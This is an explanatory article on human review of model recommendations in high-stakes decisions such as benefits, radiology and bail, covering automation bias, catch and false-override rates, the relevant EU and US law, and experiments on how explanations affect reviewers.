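# Human confirmation of a model's reasoning in high-impact decisions: effects on errors, overrides and review speed, and how to measure them

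## What a confirmation step is and why organisations use one

A confirmation step requires a person to accept, adjust or reject a model's recommendation before it takes effect. The model may be a statistical score, an image classifier or a large language model (a system trained on text that answers in prose). The reviewer is usually someone who could have made the decision without the model, for example a radiologist, a claims officer or a software engineer. Organisations use these steps for decisions that are hard to undo or where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as refusing a disability benefit, starting a patient on a drug or running a command that deletes data on a live server.

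Many systems also display the model's stated reasoning beside its recommendation. This explanation may not reflect how the model produced the recommendation. The reviewer therefore has to judge both the recommendation and the reasoning, which can be persuasive even when the recommendation is wrong.

### One claim through the workflow

In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability allowance with a form, a letter from her doctor and a year of payslips. The benefits office's model recommends refusal. Its stated reasoning is that her March payslip puts her earnings above the limit. The office can't act on the recommendation until a claims officer has reviewed it along with the reasoning and the documents. If he accepts it, the office sends the refusal letter. He can also adjust it, for instance by granting the allowance at a reduced rate, or reject it and grant the allowance in full.

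Suppose he opens the March payslip and finds that it includes back pay for the previous year, which the model counted as one month's earnings. He therefore rejects the model's recommendation to refuse. This is an override, which means any change to a recommendation or rejection of it. The override rate is the share of all recommendations that reviewers override.

He found the mistake because he opened the payslip. The stated reasoning pointed to the right document, but an officer who read only the reasoning would have found a coherent argument for refusal and might have accepted it in twenty seconds. In the office's log, that acceptance would look the same as one made after a proper check.

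The same sequence occurs when software marks a suspected tumour on a scan and a radiologist signs the report, or when a coding agent proposes a command and a developer approves it.

### Other ways to divide the work

A claims officer who decides alone has no model recommendation to rely on or to reveal a mistake. If a model acts alone, all its errors reach the claimant. In a third arrangement, the person decides first, the model then examines the same case as a second reader, and a disagreement prompts another look. This can involve the same person and software as a confirmation step, but it records the person's judgement before the model's answer can influence it.

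*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 empirical studies and groups human-AI arrangements into three broad modes: assistance or second reading, triage (where software sorts cases or hands some of them to people), and propose-and-verify. A confirmation step is part of propose-and-verify, but other modes can work better. In one study in the review, software for detecting bleeding inside the skull performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

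Strong and colleagues attribute the use of a confirmation step in clinical settings to safety constraints, professional accountability and judgement that depends on context. A doctor may know things about a patient that are not in the record, and a named person has to answer for the treatment. Organisations also use confirmation to save labour, since correcting a draft often takes less time than writing one. The review cites long fieldwork among hospital documentation specialists, who described the output of AI-enabled coding software as a "rough draft" that they validated and corrected while remaining fully responsible for it.

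These reasons conflict, because the time saving grows as the reviewer examines less of the file, while the safety benefit depends on the reviewer examining enough of it to notice a mistake. Research has often not measured the safety benefit. In all eleven of the review's studies of administrative and documentation work, a person checked and signed off the software's suggestions. Nine gathered qualitative evidence on topics such as usefulness and fit with the workflow, but only four measured the quality of the output against an external correct answer. Across the review, studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either.

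### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe an office that handles 1,000 claims with a model that gets 100 wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation correct (900)** | Correct decision stands: 855 | Underreliance: 45 |
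| **Recommendation wrong (100)** | Overreliance: 40 | Error caught: 60 |

The model error rate, *p*, is the share of recommendations that are wrong, here 100 of 1,000 (10%). The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 60 of 100 (60%). The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 45 of 900 (5%). Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means overriding correct ones. The number of wrong decisions left after review depends on all three rates.

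Each rate has its own denominator, and they are easy to confuse. The office's override rate is 105 in 1,000, or 10.5%, which combines the 60 useful overrides with the 45 harmful ones. An override of a wrong recommendation counts as a catch even if the reviewer replaces it with a different mistake, such as the wrong rate of allowance.

An ordinary log shows only the column totals, 895 acceptances and 105 overrides. To fill in the rows, the office needs an answer key, which is a judgement of the right decision in each case, made independently of both the model and the reviewer. For some decisions, later evidence provides one, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed. For a benefit claim, the office may have to pay a second officer to decide a sample of files without seeing the model's recommendation.

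### Automation bias

One explanation for the 40 missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. The term came from aviation research on automated cockpits. A crew that relied on an automated aid could act on a warning that the other instruments contradicted, or overlook a fault because the aid had raised no alarm. The idea later spread to medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) and cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings on decision aids for time-critical work.

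The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt appeared. The benefits officer who accepts a wrong refusal commits an error of commission. Errors of omission are harder to place in the table. If the model issues a recommendation on every case, wrongly accepting a recommendation of "no action needed" counts as overreliance. If the model only raises alerts, a case it misses never reaches the confirmation step, so a catch rate computed from the alerts will overstate how well the whole process catches errors.

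Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance. Missing information is another, since even a careful officer will accept a wrong refusal if his screen omits the claimant's payslips. Training him to be more sceptical would do little for the claimant, because he needs to see the payslips to catch the error.

### Three reasons for fewer overrides

Reviewers who work with the same model for months may start to override it less often and decide faster. At least three different changes can cause this.

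Learning means that the reviewer gets better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Calibration means that the reviewer accepts recommendations more or less readily than before, and the model's record justifies the change. Habituation means that the reviewer responds less strongly to a repeated prompt because of the repetition itself, not because of evidence about the model.

All three changes can shorten reviews. An officer who has learned that the model mishandles back pay goes straight to the payslips. One who has seen from past results that most of his doubts about routine claims were unfounded stops deliberating over those claims. One who has become habituated confirms recommendations without checking them. The invented figures below are for the same office, again with 1,000 claims and 100 wrong recommendations, and show how each change could produce the same fall in overrides.

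| | Wrong recommendations caught (of 100) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 900) | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| After learning | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| After calibration | 51 | 27 | 78 |
| After habituation | 40 | 38 | 78 |

A manager who watches only the last column sees the override rate drop from 10.5% to 7.8% in every case. If every error caught leads to the right decision, the office started with 85 wrong decisions after review. It now has 42 if its officers have learned, 76 if they have calibrated, and 98 if they have habituated.

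The calibrated officers accepted more wrong recommendations than before, 49 against 40, but made 18 fewer false overrides. This is an improvement if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, but not if wrongly accepting a refusal does ten times the harm of wrongly overriding a sound recommendation. Whether a reviewer's growing trust is justified therefore depends on the harm each mistake does as well as on the model's record. The three changes can also occur together, since an officer can learn to spot back pay while growing careless about everything else. A falling override rate is not enough by itself to meet the scientific criteria for habituation.

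### What the law requires

Organisations also use a confirmation step to meet legal duties. The main EU and US provisions cover the conditions for human review, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*) requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 (originally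 August 2026) for the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for the regulated products in Annex I. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that oversight should be more formal and more robust where the risk to people is high, and that its effectiveness depends significantly on design and implementation.

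Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*). It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Adding a reviewer does not automatically take a decision outside the article. Regulators interpret it to mean that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the model's output without any real influence on the result, regulators still consider the decision solely automated. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit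 score is itself an automated decision where banks give it a determining role in granting credit, as the court announced in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on the final law were still to come.

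Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. In non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends giving the clinician a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, the inputs it needs, and relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. Software that does not meet the criteria is still lawful, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Software that analyses medical images is a device however well it explains its recommendations.

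The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the agency still oversees it as a device.

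## Whether a confirmation step lowers the error rate

A reviewer removes some of the model's errors and adds some new ones. The model error rate (*p*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false-override rate (*f*) determine the net result. If overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, and overriding a correct one always leads to a wrong decision, then

errors after review = *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

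Without review, the error rate would be *p*, so the confirmation step lowers it only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*. The first product is the share of cases in which the reviewer overrides a wrong recommendation, and the second is the share in which the reviewer overrides a correct one. The step therefore lowers the error rate only if more than half of the overrides are of wrong recommendations.

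A confirmation step may barely lower the error rate, even when reviewers catch many of the model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors while overriding only 2% of its correct recommendations. Over 10,000 cases, the reviewer catches 200 errors but introduces 190, so the 10,000 reviews prevent a net ten wrong decisions and the error rate falls from 5% to 4.9%.

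If the model then improves and the reviewer stays the same, review makes the results worse:

| Model error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 cases | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 180 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 80 | 196 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 198 | 2.6% |

The break-even point for this reviewer is a model error rate of about 4.8%. But *c* and *f* may change if the model improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*, and a reviewer who notices the improvement may override less often, which would lower *f*. An organisation that replaces its model needs to measure both rates again.

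### When a caught error is not corrected

When a decision has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can catch an error and still choose another wrong answer. If only a share *r* of caught errors ends in the right decision, the first term of the formula becomes *p* × (1 − *c* × *r*).

In the example with a 5% model error rate, review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer properly corrects more than 95% of the errors they catch (*r* > 95%). At 90%, the final error rate is 5.1%, slightly worse than accepting every recommendation.

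### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Review can be worthwhile even when it raises the number of mistakes, if it prevents the more harmful kind. Suppose a coding agent proposes commands for a live server, and a developer approves or blocks each one. Blocking a good command delays the work by a few minutes, but approving a bad one might destroy customer data.

With a 2% model error rate and the same reviewer as before, 10,000 commands include 200 bad ones. Review cuts the number of bad commands that run to 120 but also blocks 196 good ones, so total mistakes rise from 200 to 316. Review still reduces total harm if running a bad command is more than 2.45 times as harmful as blocking a good one (196 good commands blocked divided by 80 bad ones blocked). If it is ten times as harmful, total harm falls by 30%, from 2,000 units to 1,396, where one unit is the harm of blocking a good command.

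The saving of 604 units doesn't include the cost of the reviewer's time. It comes from 10,000 reviews, or about 0.06 units per review. If a review costs more than that, the organisation would do better to require confirmation only for the riskiest commands.

The calculation is more complicated when the model can recommend either outcome. A benefits officer who overrides a correct refusal pays someone who doesn't qualify, but overriding a correct grant leaves an eligible person without money, which may be much worse. The office should therefore calculate the balance separately for refusals and grants, because review may be worthwhile for one and harmful for the other.

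### Experiments that counted changes in both directions

Most experiments compare people who use a model with people who work alone, which shows whether the model improves the person's decisions. The formula instead shows whether the person improves the model's decisions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then two weeks later judged the same images with software that displayed its own estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

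In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the software. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Yet the mean distance between the experts' estimates and the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points under a ten-second countdown. Estimates can move closer to the truth on most images and still cross the line in the wrong direction on a few. A laboratory that uses the estimate to decide whether to sequence a sample would care more about the crossings.

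Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown (19 in 280 assessments each), but the countdown made them more severe. After a harmful switch, the final estimate was on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assessments. Because the denominator includes cases where the software was right, the figure is not the probability that an expert will follow wrong advice. The experiment had no second round without software. Some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, so the software may not have caused all 67 switches.

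In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, the larger problem was good advice that doctors ignored. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos with and without software that highlighted suspicious tissue. Laboratory examination of tissue samples supplied the answer key. Their published counts cover 1,034 decisions:

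| | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software correct (880)** | 715 | 165 |
| **Software wrong (154)** | 55 | 99 |

In these counts, the software was wrong in 15% of decisions. The endoscopists caught 36% of its errors and overrode 19% of its correct results. They were wrong in 31% of decisions when working alone and 25.5% with the software. The software improved their results, but their overrides left the final error rate well above the software's own 15%. According to the formula, with the same catch and false-override rates, overrides would reduce errors only if the software were wrong more than about 34% of the time.

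In 154 of the 165 false overrides, the endoscopist started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it despite correct advice. In interviews afterwards, many participants could not give a specific reason for disregarding the software beyond a feeling that it was wrong.

Roser and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists would have got about 16% more cases right if they had always followed the software. That estimate leaves out the 55 software errors that the endoscopists caught. Subtracting these leaves a net gain of 110 decisions, or about 11%. The overrides could still have reduced harm if each caught error mattered more than three times as much as each false override. This is plausible if the caught errors were missed cancers, but the counts combine missed cancers with false alarms.

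In an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023, wrong suggestions made even experienced readers much less accurate. The experiment had 27 radiologists grade mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with a suggested grade beside each image. The suggestions came from a simulated AI system and were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

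Accepting every suggestion would have produced a 30% error rate. The reported percentages imply error rates of about 38% for the least experienced readers and 29% for the most experienced, so only the most experienced did slightly better than the simulated system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence of harm in practice.

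Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also found a difference by experience. When their software suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. But only about ten of the study's 84 decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so these figures are very uncertain. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

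### What wrong advice does to trained doctors

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when they have training in AI and are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

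Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six cases had flawed advice, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who didn't look at the advice.

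The comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial measured the difference between good and bad advice. It can't show whether the doctors would have done better without any advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

The catch rate can change, however. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The researchers derived the ratings from three other language models that had assessed the same cases, so the result may depend on the quality of the ratings.

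### Comparisons with the better of the two

A broader test is whether a person and a model together do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the model did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

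The outcome depended on whether people or the AI performed better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same meta-analysis that the combination gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. The formula helps explain this. A strong model leaves reviewers few errors to catch and many correct recommendations that they could wrongly override. A weaker reviewer is also worse at telling errors from correct recommendations.

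The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

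These averages are a poor guide to any single workflow. The experiments include creative tasks as well as decisions, and their results vary widely. Many let people consult the AI as they worked rather than review a finished recommendation. In the 2026 update, arrangements that gave people and AI different parts of a task did better than others, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory. They also note that the AI agents may have missed studies or extracted figures incorrectly.

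In one trial in Sánchez's review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. A hospital that compared only the first two figures would conclude that the model was of little use.

### Judges who override risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal history, and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

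A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she prefers to release more people in general. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of those she released with the expected rate among the 80% the algorithm scored as safest. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but wanted to release more people would match its misconduct rate. Any difference would reflect her skill at predicting misconduct.

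Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the results of judges who released nearly everyone in a risk group to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. These shares are more reliable than a ranking of individual judges, because most judges had too few cases for a precise estimate.

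The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar kinds of defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The extra detentions did not measurably reduce misconduct.

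A judge who cares about something other than average misconduct could look unskilled by this measure. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also found similar results when they counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their social cost. The method would be harder to apply to decisions with several legitimate aims, such as sentencing.

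Angelova and colleagues summarise mixed findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test-based recommendation made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

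Overrides also depend on how much blame reviewers face for mistakes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation face less blame if the defendant reoffends. A reviewer protected in this way may accept a recommendation despite doubting it.

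Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, when public scrutiny was greater. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the vote.

### Whether laboratory error rates are inflated

Experimenters usually show reviewers far more errors than a well-tested model would make. One group in the ChatGPT-4o trial saw wrong recommendations in half of its cases, and reviewers in the mammography experiment saw them in 30%. Experimenters do this because, at a 1% error rate, a session of 40 cases would often contain no errors. An objection to such experiments is that they exaggerate the danger of relying on a model.

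A reviewer who follows every wrong recommendation does much less damage when 1% of recommendations are wrong than when 30% are, but review does not necessarily work better outside the laboratory. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors must keep false overrides below 0.4% of all cases, or review will add at least as many errors as it removes. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because people who see one in every third case may become suspicious and check more carefully, while people who rarely see one may stop looking. In that case, laboratory studies would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

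The bail study suggests that harmful overrides also happen outside artificial experiments, since the judges used a real algorithm and their decisions had real consequences. Bail is a special case, though, because a judge has to predict future behaviour and can't find the right answer in the file. A radiologist or claims officer often has better evidence.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, provides a more encouraging field result from breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial shows that radiologists can work well with AI when the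 condition is rare. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' overrides improved on the software's decisions.

Measuring a catch rate at realistic error rates takes many cases. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 reviewed cases will contain about ten wrong recommendations. If the reviewer catches four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

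## What reasoning to show the reviewer

The material shown to a reviewer beside a recommendation can change both the catch rate and the false-override rate. An explanation may help the reviewer find evidence they had missed, or it may make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The main options are below, applied to the disability claim in which the model wrongly counted back pay as one month's earnings.

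| Shown with the recommendation | What the claims officer would see |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "Refuse" |
| Confidence figure | "Refuse, 87% confident" |
| Highlighted region | The total on the March payslip, marked in yellow |
| Narrative rationale | A paragraph arguing that the claimant earns too much |
| Step-by-step reasoning | The earnings limit, her March earnings, the comparison and the conclusion |
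| List of alternatives | Refusal, a reduced rate and the full rate, ranked, with a reason for each |
| Checkable evidence | The March payslip, open at the relevant lines, beside the rule on earnings |

An officer can use an accurate confidence figure to tell when an error is likely, but not where to look for it. The highlight shows him the right number but not what the model inferred from it. The narrative and the step-by-step version both state the inference, but he can accept either without opening a document. If he opens the payslip, he can see that part of the total is back pay.

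Organisations can combine these options. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation system that gives reviewers a justification for each criterion, with excerpts from the source document and links to the relevant policy clauses. The aim is to let reviewers verify a claim without repeating the whole evaluation.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A radiology experiment found a clear benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

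- plain output, with one diagnosis and little or no explanation (63 words on average)
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short reason for each (209 words)
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (189 words)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those with plain output (0.3 to 14.2). Compared with no model, scores were 5.0 points higher with plain output and 2.5 points higher with the list, but neither gain was statistically significant.

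GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it was asked to explain its steps and 75% with the plain prompt, a difference of one case in 20. Some of the radiologists' gain may therefore have come from better diagnoses rather than from seeing the reasoning.

The researchers checked this in two ways. The advantage remained when they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with plain output. The second check is inconclusive, though, because it leaves out the cases in which the choice of format made the most difference.

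Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to radiologists being better able to judge whether the model was right. They also published how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, which allows a closer look:

| Format | Model's diagnosis correct, explanation correct | Diagnosis correct, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation correct | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
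|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first item) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but about as many as those who saw plain output. The step-by-step and plain-output groups each caught roughly 70% of wrong diagnoses. They differed mainly in cases where the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors. In those cases, the step-by-step group overrode 6% of the diagnoses and the plain-output group overrode 19%. Step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to have reduced false overrides more than it helped radiologists catch errors. The comparison is rough, because the model was wrong in only four cases with one format and five with the other.

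The list did worst when its first diagnosis was wrong, even though the right answer was sometimes further down. The first diagnosis was correct in 65% of cases, and the correct one was among the five in 80%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of others. Having the model rank alternatives may therefore not get reviewers to consider them.

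### Written explanations for doctors and lay people

A larger pair of experiments on skin disease found that explanations affected lay people and physicians differently. The 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the detailed figures. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, reports the same contrast.

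In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether skin marks were melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the model was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's unaided judgements.

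| Shown with the prediction | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation raised accuracy the most when the model was right and lowered it the most when the model was wrong, which suggests that it made people more inclined to follow the model in either case. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but the extra loss from a written explanation when the model was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

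More compliance can still raise accuracy when the model is better than the person. Compared with a confidence figure alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would raise average accuracy as long as the model was wrong less than about 42% of the time. This assumes that a missed melanoma and a false alarm are equally harmful. It is also weak support for a confirmation step, because the model alone was right 83% of the time and people with the written explanation were right about 77% of the time. An office that compares formats by accuracy alone could choose the one that makes its reviewers least likely to catch an error.

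The second experiment asked 153 primary care physicians for their three most likely diagnoses in 12 cases. Without the model, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The model was right in about 79% of cases, and using it raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average.

Physicians did best when the model gave its confidence but no explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better (p = 0.268), so the experiment doesn't establish that written explanations made physicians less accurate. With explanations, physicians' confidence did match their accuracy more closely than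 when they worked without the model.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise when the model erred. But the physicians' accuracy may already have been low without the model, and a doctor who would have been wrong anyway doesn't become less accurate by copying the model's wrong diagnosis. Accuracy alone therefore can't show how often physicians rejected bad advice.

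The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more than the physicians did, which supports the explanation based on expertise. Lay people who got answers right only when the model did had also been less accurate without it (66%, compared with 73% for the others), so the people with the most to gain from the model were also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study also on melanoma, was more favourable to explanations. It found that diagnosis improved with explanations that resembled a dermatologist's own.

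### Narrative reasons in a field experiment

When a decision rests on opinion as well as fact, a reviewer may have less to check an explanation against. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health competition and made 3,002 pass-or-reject decisions. They worked alone, with recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale.

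Evaluators who saw the model's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, especially when the model recommended rejection. Showing the rationale as well increased agreement further, but it didn't improve decisions compared with showing the recommendation alone. The researchers found that persuasive rationales and those consistent across criteria drove the agreement.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a newer version of the research is less favourable to the rationales. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a narrative. The narratives made evaluators more likely to reject entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. The paper attributes these effects to the narratives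 "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

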